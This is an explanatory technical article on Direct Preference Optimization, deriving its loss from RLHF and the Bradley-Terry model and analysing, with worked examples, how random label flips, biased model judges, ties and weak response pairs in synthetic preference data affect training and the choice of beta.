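# Direct Preference Optimization and its sensitivity to noisy synthetic preference data

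## Preference pairs and the ways in which they go wrong

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO dates from May 2023, and developers widely adopted it after a few successful models used it later that year, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

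Human labellers supplied the comparisons at first. Good comparisons take a lot of time and money to collect, so developers now use language models and automatic checks to produce many of them. Pairs whose responses, labels or both come from machines are called synthetic preference data. Some of the labels are wrong, and DPO has no step to catch them. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) point out in *PLC-DPO* that DPO treats every label as completely reliable.

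### From supervised fine-tuning to RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and therefore to any whole response. Researchers who train language models on preferences call the model a policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions, which in this case are tokens.

A model that has only been pretrained on internet text continues text and does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with unrelated web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes much of this. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable.

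The prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" might have two answers. Answer A is "About six minutes, then into cold water." Answer B is "About twelve minutes, then into cold water," which gives a hard yolk. SFT on answer A raises the probability of each of its tokens. The probability of "twelve" falls a little because probabilities must sum to one, but so does the probability of every other word that could have appeared in that place, so the training doesn't single out "twelve" as a likely mistake.

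Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that contrast. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Its three-stage method became standard.

1. SFT. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on example responses to about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward model. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number for a prompt and a response. For the egg prompt it should output a higher number for A than for B.
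3. Reinforcement learning. The policy wrote its own responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the policy towards responses with high scores.

In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain how PPO does this. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected reward from each point in a response. PPO raises a token's probability if it led to a better outcome than estimated and lowers it if the outcome was worse. To keep each update small, PPO also compares the token's new probability with its old one and gives no further credit for a change once their ratio has moved outside a narrow band around 1.

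The reward model only approximates what labellers want. A policy that climbs its score for long enough can end up with responses that score well and are no good, a failure known as overoptimisation. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Leaving aside an optional term for pretraining text, their third stage maximises the average of

reward(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

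over prompts x and responses y. Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model (a frozen copy of the SFT model), and beta sets the price of departing from it. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between answers A and B, and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the policy had not moved.

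Xiao and Zhu count four models in RLHF: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. DPO uses only the policy and the reference model.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Labellers supply comparisons, but a reward model has to output a score for a single response. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It makes the probability that A wins a comparison with B the logistic function, σ, of the difference between their rewards:

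P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A has a reward of 2.0 and answer B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that A is preferred is about 0.82. Training a reward model minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the observed labels. Here the loss is about 0.2 if the label favours A and about 1.7 if it favours B. A label that contradicts a confident model therefore has a large effect on the training update, whether or not the label is right.

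The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of −8.0 and −9.5 give the same 82%, so a comparison does not show whether either answer is good.

The formula also allows labellers to disagree without anyone making a mistake. Labellers who follow it pick answer B 18% of the time, so two of them judging independently agree on this pair about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). Ouyang and colleagues found a similar rate among their training labellers, who agreed 72.6% of the time, averaged over easy and hard pairs. They considered this figure quite high.

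### How machines make the pairs

In the model-as-judge approach, a developer can show both egg answers to a strong language model and ask which is better. Lambert lists UltraFeedback as the first prominent dataset of synthetic pairs. He warns that models such as GPT-4 are known to be biased towards long answers and answers that resemble their own.

A reward model can also do the labelling. The developer samples many responses to each prompt, scores them all, and pairs a high scorer with a low one. Lambert describes the same sampling and scoring as a way to pick good responses for further SFT, and reports that 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt are usual. In his worked example, one prompt has four responses with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Even the best and worst differ by only 0.5, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 62% preference. A DPO dataset would still label the two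 responses "chosen" and "rejected", just as it would if the preference were 99%.

Some tasks have answers that a program can check, so no judge is needed. *Q-Reflector* (2026) describes a model that gives a verdict on a computer action from screenshots taken before and after it. The researchers sampled five responses per case and put those with the correct verdict in the chosen pool and those with the opposite verdict in the rejected pool. They obtained 559 pairs from 880 cases. The check covers only the verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation. A chosen response may have reached the right verdict by bad reasoning, and DPO raises the probability of the whole response, including that reasoning.

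For agents, meaning models that carry out tasks in many steps, developers often build preference pairs from single actions. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's task, with its actions and the environment's replies in order. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, start from expert trajectories. At each step, they use the expert's action as the chosen one and sample four candidate actions from the student, the model in training. They discard any candidates that match the expert's action or that the software cannot parse, and use the most probable of the rest as the rejected action. *EvoCUA* (2026) describes a variant in which the algorithm finds the step where a failed attempt departs from a successful one and builds the pair there. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an automatic checker marks every step PASS or FAIL, and each pair consists of a passing and a failing action from different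 attempts that had reached the same web page in the same state.

The expert-against-student method assumes that the expert's action is right and that a different action is worse. This is often true, but many tasks have more than one good next step, and then the label is arbitrary.

These methods also differ in where the responses come from. Responses are on-policy if they are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy otherwise. Chen and Yuille's rejected actions are on-policy and their chosen actions are off-policy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws a related distinction between offline training, which uses a dataset collected beforehand, and online training, which gathers new comparisons during training. Offline data can start out on-policy and become off-policy as the model changes.

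Practitioners disagree about how much on-policy data matters. Lambert reports that work around the Tülu 3 models in late 2024 suggested that DPO needs some responses from the model being trained, so that it acts on text the model would actually produce. According to a later view, Delta Learning, the difference between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained on chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and rejected responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

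### Four kinds of fault

Random flips are the simplest fault. Someone clicks the wrong button, or a script swaps the two columns in some records, and answer B is recorded as chosen. Every pair has the same chance of being swapped, and the share of swapped pairs is the flip rate. Genuine disagreement in the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, occurs mostly on close pairs. A simulated labeller in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies the two separately, first drawing a label with Bradley-Terry odds and then flipping it with a fixed probability. With a flip rate of 20%, the egg pair's 82% drops to about 69%, and no pair can exceed 80%.

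Systematic error follows a pattern. Suppose answer B were a confident paragraph on heat and egg proteins that still recommended twelve minutes. A judge with a length bias would choose it over the short correct answer, and would make the same kind of mistake on other prompts. Researchers simulate systematic error in several ways. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes labels flipped according to response length, so that shorter answers win. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), flips concentrate on pairs that stand out on a feature unrelated to the true preference. *ABC-Align* (2026) gives perhaps the clearest formal description. The true reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, w · x, while the biased teacher consistently uses a slightly different reward, (w + μv) · x, where v is a fixed random direction and μ sets the strength of the bias.

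The two responses in a pair can also have no real difference. "About six minutes, then into cold water" and "Boil it for six minutes and cool it in cold water" are the same advice, so either label would be arbitrary. DPO still raises the probability of one relative to the other, so the model learns their surface differences. Chen and Yuille therefore discard student actions that match the expert's, as two tool calls may differ only in formatting or argument order. The simulated labeller in *To Go Far, Go Together* gives near-ties a label of 0.5 instead of picking a winner.

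Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue for training on close pairs, specifically those with the smallest gaps as scored by a model already trained with DPO. They reason that a model is least certain about these pairs and so has most to learn from them. This holds only if the small gap reflects a subtle but real difference. They also rank pairs by the signed gap, so the pairs where the scoring model prefers the rejected response come first, and one would expect to find flipped labels among them.

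Finally, both responses can be bad. Answer B, which recommends twelve minutes, is closer to the truth than an answer that recommends fifteen, so a label preferring it is correct, but neither gives a soft yolk. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, the training procedure treats this pair the same as one between a good answer and a slightly better one. *To Go Far, Go Together* has its simulated labeller skip a query when even the better option falls below a threshold. If Delta Learning is right, skipping may discard useful data, because a correct comparison between two weak answers still moves the model in the right direction.

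Cho and colleagues use a single category, the "tie", for pairs with no clear direction, including those where both responses are similarly good or similarly bad. It helps to separate direction from quality more strictly, because a pair can have a clear direction but no good answer, as the egg pair at twelve and fifteen minutes does.

### Why the kinds must be kept apart

Random flips and bias need different repairs, because collecting more labels helps correct random flips but reinforces a bias. If labellers who all know that A is right give a hundred labels on the original egg pair, with a flip rate of 20%, about 80 labels will favour A and the majority will be correct. If the hundred labels come instead from a judge that always picks the longer answer, all of them will favour B, the long paragraph.

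A single flip rate does not describe a judge that strongly prefers longer answers. Its error rate is close to zero when the better answer is longer and close to 100% when the better answer is shorter. Several proposed repairs to DPO assume one rate for the whole dataset, so their corrections will be too strong on some pairs and too weak on others. We can therefore learn only a limited amount about training on a biased judge's labels from experiments that flip labels at random.

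Pairs with no real difference have no correct label to restore, so it makes sense to drop them or weaken their effect. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* concedes that no method can undo flipped labels on near-ties, because the responses contain too little evidence of which label is correct.

Relabelling does not help when both responses in a pair are bad, because the label was already correct. The pair needs a better response from an expert or a stronger model. This fault is also the easiest to confuse with a cause outside the labels, such as a lack of SFT. A model that has had no SFT on a task will probably produce mostly bad responses to it, so most of its on-policy pairs will contain two bad responses. If DPO then fails, the labels may all have been correct, and the remedy may be supervised initialisation, which is SFT on the task or its format before DPO.

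## How DPO replaces the reward model and reinforcement learning

RLHF trains a reward model on the preference pairs and then trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The policy-training step has an exact closed-form solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) substitutes that solution into the reward model's loss function, which turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy. DPO minimises this loss directly on the pairs.

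### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt x, RLHF maximises the average reward r(x, y) of the policy's responses y, minus beta times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Developers normally use reinforcement learning for this because generating text means picking discrete tokens, and ordinary gradients cannot pass through those picks. But if the policy could be any probability distribution over responses, not just one that a particular network can produce, algebra gives the maximum in three steps.

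1. Divide the objective by −β. Maximising it now means minimising the average of log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − r(x, y)/β.
2. Define a new distribution, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The divisor Z(x), known as the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.
3. Rewrite the average from step 1 using π*. It becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy affects only the KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The minimum is therefore at π = π*.

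So the best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. A smaller β makes the reweighting sharper.

The two egg answers from earlier have rewards of 2.0 for A (six minutes) and 0.5 for B (twelve minutes). For simplicity, we assume that they are the only possible responses, that the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and that beta is 1. The reweighted values are 0.5 · e^2.0 = 3.69 and 0.5 · e^0.5 = 0.82, so their sum, Z, is about 4.52. Dividing each value by Z gives the best policy, which produces A 82% of the time and B 18%.

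Nobody can compute Z for real text, because it is a sum over every possible response. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*), which makes roughly 10^51 possible responses of just ten tokens. The formula for π* was known before DPO, but this sum made it hard to use.

### How the partition function cancels

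Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β · log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The first term is beta times the log-ratio, which is the log-probability of a response under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The second term depends on the prompt but not on the response. In the egg example, the log-ratio is 0.49 for A and −1.01 for B. Adding log Z (1.51) to each gives back the rewards of 2.0 and 0.5.

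The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same β · log Z(x) term, which cancels in the subtraction. For the egg answers, the reward gap is 0.49 − (−1.01) = 1.5, whatever the value of Z(x).

What remains is beta times the difference between the two log-ratios, called the margin. Write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one (the winner and the loser). The final step replaces the ideal policy π* with the network in training, π, and fits it to the labels exactly as one would fit a reward model:

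loss = − log σ( β · log [ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log [ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. Computing the loss for a pair requires only the log-probabilities of its two responses under the model being trained and the reference model. The reference model's log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once and store them. The loss treats each response as a single block of text, although researchers have adapted it to train agents on tasks with several turns.

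Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a log-ratio can represent the same preferences as any reward a separate network could learn. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt give the same preferences and the same best policy. Each family of such functions contains exactly one of the form beta times a log-ratio, provided that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this result.

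The proof concerns which rewards DPO can represent, but Zeng and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't fully determine the policy. In the derivation, π* is by definition the best policy for some reward, but the network that replaces it doesn't have to be. In their example with three possible responses, the reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never produces the third, and the only preference pair favours the first over the second. DPO can bring the loss to zero by driving the probability of the second response to zero. The loss is then the same however the policy divides its probability between the first response and the third. RLHF would put all the probability on the first response, because the KL penalty rules out responses that the reference model never produces.

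The example breaks the condition in the proof, which real language models meet because they give every response at least a tiny probability. But the difficulty would remain if the reference model gave the third response one chance in a million. The DPO loss would still contain no term for that response, because DPO measures departure from the reference model only on the responses in its dataset. In RLHF, by contrast, the KL penalty would be large if the model shifted much probability to it.

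### The weight on each pair

The gradient of the loss shows how a pair changes the policy. For one pair it is

− β · σ(−margin) · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ]

where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the network's parameters. Training steps go in the opposite direction to the gradient, so they raise the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) is the weight of the pair. It equals one minus the probability that the policy, read as a reward model, currently gives to the label.

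Suppose beta is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response, and about one twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.474, and the weight is σ(−0.5), or 0.378.

Suppose someone had swapped the label on this pair. The responses and both models are the same, but the margin is now −0.5. The loss rises to 0.974 and the weight to 0.622. The gradient from the swapped pair is 1.65 times as large as the gradient from the correct one and points in the opposite direction.

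The gap widens as the policy becomes more confident:

| Margin in favour of the better response | Loss with correct label | Weight with correct label | Loss with swapped label | Weight with swapped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.993 |

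When training starts from the reference model, every log-ratio is zero and all pairs have the same weight. As the policy learns, correct pairs that it already agrees with fade out, while wrong pairs that it contradicts approach full weight. In a batch of 100 pairs like the one above, with 20 labels swapped, the correct pairs have a total weight of about 30 and the swapped pairs one of about 12. The correct pairs still win, but a fifth of the data supplies 29% of the weight. (The size of the actual update also depends on the responses themselves, since each one has its own derivative.)

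This weighting makes sense because correctly labelled pairs that the policy gets wrong are the most useful training examples, and they also have negative margins. But the loss contains nothing to distinguish these hard pairs from mislabelled ones.

Removing the weight also causes problems. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, an older method that, without this weight, raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. On summarisation prompts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without a shrinking weight, training keeps lowering the log-probability of rejected responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes another solution from the same period, SLiC-HF. Its ranking term drops to zero once the chosen response is ahead by a fixed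 amount, whereas DPO's weight shrinks gradually and never quite reaches zero.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. A log-ratio of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one gives the same margin of 0.5 as +2 and −3, but with the negative pair the chosen response is less probable than it was under the reference model. The lost probability has gone to other text, which may be better or worse than either response.

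### What DPO removes, and what goes with it

DPO removes the reward model, sampling during training, and the value function.

The reward model's loss has the same form as DPO's, so a mislabelled pair affects a reward model in the same way. But developers can examine a reward model before it affects the policy. They can test it on a few hundred pairs that they trust, see whether it scores long answers higher, and retrain it if it does. In one of their PPO comparisons, Rafailov and colleagues kept the version of the reward model that was most accurate on held-out pairs. DPO trains the policy directly on the labels. A developer can still calculate beta times the log-ratio for trusted pairs and look for errors, but by then the policy has already learned from the bad labels. A separate reward model doesn't filter out bad labels by itself, so it is an advantage only if someone inspects it.

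RLHF also uses the reward model to score new responses from the policy, so its last stage needs prompts but no new preference labels. DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset. If the policy starts producing a new kind of bad response during training, the dataset may contain no example of it, and then nothing in the loss corrects it. Zeng and colleagues warn that DPO can perform much worse when the policy's own responses differ from those in the dataset.

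DPO saves a lot of engineering by not sampling responses during training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists what online reinforcement learning needs in addition to the model being trained: a system to generate responses, a system to check them, software to coordinate the two, and repeated transfers of the updated weights to the machines that generate text. DPO needs none of this, so running it is much like running supervised fine-tuning.

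The value function makes PPO's updates less noisy but requires more training and memory. Rafailov and colleagues argue that it serves the same purpose as the log Z term, which RLHF has to estimate and DPO cancels exactly. However, DPO lacks PPO's separate estimates for different points in a response and applies one weight to all the tokens.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to six billion parameters.

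In the sentiment task, a model had to continue a film review in a positive tone. GPT-2-large was first fine-tuned on IMDb reviews with supervised learning. It then wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and a sentiment classifier labelled the six possible pairs from each set of four, producing 150,000 synthetic preference pairs. The same classifier served as the true reward in the evaluation, so every label was correct by definition. The experiment therefore tests how well DPO optimises a known reward, but not how it copes with labelling errors.

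The original DPO paper reports 22 training runs across several methods, with different settings for how far the policy could move, and plots the reward against the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly instead of learning a reward model. Both methods have the same objective, so the result suggests that PPO did not fully optimise it.

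In the summarisation task, models summarised Reddit posts. The preference labels came from humans, and training started from a version of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on human-written summaries. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO won 57%, each with its sampling temperature (the randomness of its word choice) set to zero. At higher temperatures, PPO got much worse and DPO declined less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons against the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

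Human judges then compared DPO with PPO directly and preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4's preference depended on the prompt. It preferred DPO 47% of the time when asked which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when the question also mentioned conciseness. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed that the simpler question made GPT-4 favour longer, more repetitive summaries than humans did. GPT-4 was only evaluating the results here, but the same wording would have affected the labels if it had been producing training pairs.

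The dialogue task used about 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, each ending in two responses and a human preference label. No suitable fine-tuned model was available, so the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses and then ran DPO on the resulting model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the chosen responses in the test set, as judged by GPT-4. It did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, a method far too slow for everyday use.

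The dialogue result is weaker evidence against PPO. The researchers could not find a prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the untuned Pythia model, so they used the best-of-128 method as a rough substitute for PPO. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a later comparison on Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. Such comparisons depend partly on the starting model.

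In all three tasks, DPO started from a model trained with supervised fine-tuning, and the labels were either perfect by construction or came from humans. The 2023 results therefore show that DPO works under favourable conditions, but leave open what happens when a machine supplies wrong labels or the model has had no supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in performance late in the dialogue training and asked whether overoptimisation was the cause.

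### DPO beside online reinforcement learning

Developers have since returned to reinforcement learning for tasks where a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming. These tasks don't require a learned reward model. *PaperGym* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as this approach is called, as the dominant way to train models to reason. A common algorithm for it is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a value function.

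Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested whether DPO's loss or its fixed dataset limited its performance. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they updated the response-generating model with the latest weights. Offline DPO used responses from the starting model throughout, while online DPO updated the generating model after every training step. For mathematics, a checker sorted the responses, and each pair used a random correct response as the chosen one and a random incorrect response as the rejected one. For general instructions, a reward model scored the responses, and each pair used the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.

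| Training method | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Math500 is a set of mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a GPT-4 judge to compare answers to general instructions, correcting for length. Offline DPO improved on the starting model but fell well behind every other method. With fresh responses, DPO matched GRPO in mathematics and did somewhat better on AlpacaEval. The responses didn't have to be completely fresh, as DPO still scored 58.9% on Math500 when the generator was updated only every 100 steps. The fixed dataset therefore seems to explain most of offline DPO's shortfall.

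Online DPO needs sampling during training and something to score the samples, so it loses much of the original method's simplicity. It also labels new pairs throughout training, so any bias in the reward model used for scoring will enter each new batch.

Other developers keep DPO offline and put it between supervised fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives scores after each stage for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model scored 66.2% after SFT, 70.7% after DPO and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the scores were 75.8%, 81.9% and 83.5%. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the score fell from 83.9% to 80.6% after DPO, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.0%.

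The Olmo developers included DPO because more supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on responses from the larger Qwen 3 model made their own model worse, while DPO on the Delta Learning pairs, which match such responses with much weaker ones, improved it. They also found that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. This suggests that a model can learn something from comparing two responses that it would not learn from imitating the better one, at least when the gap in quality is large and it is almost certain which response is better.

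*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) uses the same sequence at a much smaller scale, taking a one-billion-parameter Llama model through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Some developers go directly from SFT to reinforcement learning. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program could check the answer to every prompt in that model's reinforcement learning data, so the developers avoided a learned reward model, whose noise might have dominated training. A program can't check most conversation, summarisation or advice this way, so a person or a model still has to judge which response is better.

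## What theory predicts about beta and wrong labels

Suppose 100 labellers compare the same two responses and 90 of them choose the first. In DPO, those 90 labels raise the margin in favour of the first response and the other 10 lower it. When the margin reaches 2.20, the policy, treated as a reward model, gives the first response a 90% chance of winning. A label's weight is one minus the probability that the policy gives it, so each of the 90 labels then has a weight of 0.1 and each of the 10 has a weight of 0.9. The weights in each group add up to 9, so the two groups cancel out and the margin stops moving.

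The average loss is lowest at this balance point. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state the general rule, a standard property of logistic losses, in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. If q is the probability that a label favours the first response, the loss is lowest when the margin equals log(q/(1−q)), the log-odds of the observed preference. The log-odds are 0 when q is 50% and 2.20 when q is 90%, and they grow without limit as q approaches 100%.

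### Beta at the optimum

Dividing the margin by beta gives the optimal difference between the two log-ratios:

log-ratio(first) − log-ratio(second) = log(q/(1−q)) / β

A larger beta therefore keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model. The table shows this for the 90% preference, assuming the two responses are the only possible ones and the reference model writes each half the time.

| Beta | Optimal difference in log-ratios | How often the policy writes the second response |
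|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 39% |
| 1 | 2.20 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 4.39 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 22.0 | about once in 3.5 billion |

With a beta of 1, the policy matches the labellers' split. With a beta of 0.1, a common setting, it almost never writes the second response, although one labeller in ten preferred it. These predictions apply at the optimum, which a real training run may never reach, so experiments that vary beta may not match them.

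The formula determines how far the policy moves from the reference model, but not which response ends up more probable. If the reference model is 99 times as likely to write the second response as the first, the optimal policy at a beta of 1 is still 11 times as likely to write the second. Wills and colleagues therefore count DPO as correct on a pair if the policy favors the preferred response over the other one more than the reference model does.

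### Beta during training

Some papers describe beta's effect the other way round, with a larger beta making the model follow the preferences more strongly. The gradient may explain this. Beta multiplies the gradient of the loss, and every pair has a weight of one half at the start of training, so doubling beta doubles the gradient at that point. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derive the effect under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The margin's rate of change contains beta squared, with one factor from the gradient and the other from the margin's definition as beta times the difference in log-ratios. The difference therefore starts to grow at a rate proportional to beta.

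For the 90% preference, if training adjusted the difference directly with a learning rate of 1, the difference after ten steps would be about 1.5 with a beta of 0.5 and about 0.4 with a beta of 0.1. The run with the smaller beta would overtake the other at around step 125 and eventually settle at 22.0, while the run with the larger beta would settle at 4.4. Someone who stopped both runs after ten steps would conclude that a larger beta moves the policy further.

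Both observations are correct, but only the one about the optimum describes beta's role as a penalty. The speed of early training depends on the training algorithm, and a developer could cancel beta's effect on it by changing the learning rate.

Adaptive optimisers do much of this cancelling automatically. Adam, which is widely used for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so a constant factor like beta that multiplies every gradient largely drops out. Beta still affects how much weight each pair gets. The same difference in log-ratios gives a larger margin when beta is larger, so pairs that the policy already agrees with lose weight sooner. With Adam, two runs that differ only in beta should therefore start at about the same speed, and the one with the larger beta should slow down first. This is consistent with the optimum,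 where a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

### Random flips

Let p be the true probability that labellers prefer the first response, and ε the flip rate. A label favours the first response if it originally did so and nobody flipped it, or if it originally favoured the second and somebody did. The observed preference is therefore

q = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

If the true probability p that one response is preferred is 0.90 and 20% of labels are flipped at random, the probability q that the label favors that response is 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal difference in log-ratios between the two responses falls from 22.0 to 10.5.

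*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) states this as a theorem about DPO. If true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and each label flips independently with a probability ε below one half, the model that minimises the DPO loss on the noisy data predicts that the first response wins with probability p + (1 − 2p) · ε, where p is the prediction learned on clean data. The two predictions differ by 2ε · |p − 1/2|, or 0.16 for our pair. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to fit every pair.

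| Flip rate | Observed preference | Log-odds | Optimal difference at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 22.0 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 15.2 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The optimal difference shrinks but keeps its sign when the flip rate is below one half. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula for q gives q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2), so the observed preference stays on the same side of 50% as the true one. Wills and colleagues prove that the best possible ordering of the two responses depends only on this sign. DPO therefore still ranks the right response higher in every pair in this idealised setting, even with 40% of the labels flipped.

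The shrinkage looks like the effect of a larger beta, but its size differs from pair to pair, so lowering beta would over-correct the close pairs or under-correct the clear ones. With a beta of 0.1, flipping 20% of labels has the same effect as raising beta to 0.21 for our pair, 0.17 for a 60% preference, and 0.34 for a 99% preference. At that flip rate, no observed preference can exceed 80%, which caps the log-odds at 1.39.

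A second theorem by Liang and colleagues concerns whether a partly trained model can identify wrong labels by their high loss. Suppose a dataset has a flip rate of 30% and contains one correctly labelled pair and one flipped pair, each with a true preference of 60%. At the noisy optimum, the model gives the correct label a probability of 54% and the flipped label 46%. The flipped pair is guaranteed to have the higher loss only if the model's predictions are within 4 percentage points of that optimum. For two pairs with 90% preferences and a flip rate of 20%, the margin is 24 points. Filtering by loss therefore works much earlier in training for clear mistakes than for close calls.

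### Errors that follow a pattern

Random flips can't reverse a preference because they affect labels for both responses equally. A judge's errors may not. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, use a more general formula in which each pair has two error rates:

q = (1 − ε₀) · p + ε₁ · (1 − p)

Here ε₀ is the probability that label noise changes the recorded preference from the first response to the second, and ε₁ is the probability of the opposite change. Both can depend on the prompt and the responses.

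Careful labellers prefer the short, correct egg answer A to the long, confident, wrong answer B 82% of the time. If a judge with a length bias flips 70% of the labels that should favour A but only 2% of those that should favour B, the observed preference for A is 0.30 × 0.82 + 0.02 × 0.18, or about 0.25. The log-odds are then −1.10, and at a beta of 0.1 the optimal difference is −11.0, so DPO moves the policy towards the wrong answer.

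The overall error rate would not reveal the problem. If one pair in seven were like this one and the judge made no other mistakes, only about 8% of all labels would be wrong. If the same number of errors were spread randomly across all pairs, the observed preference for A would be 77%, and DPO would still move the policy towards A.

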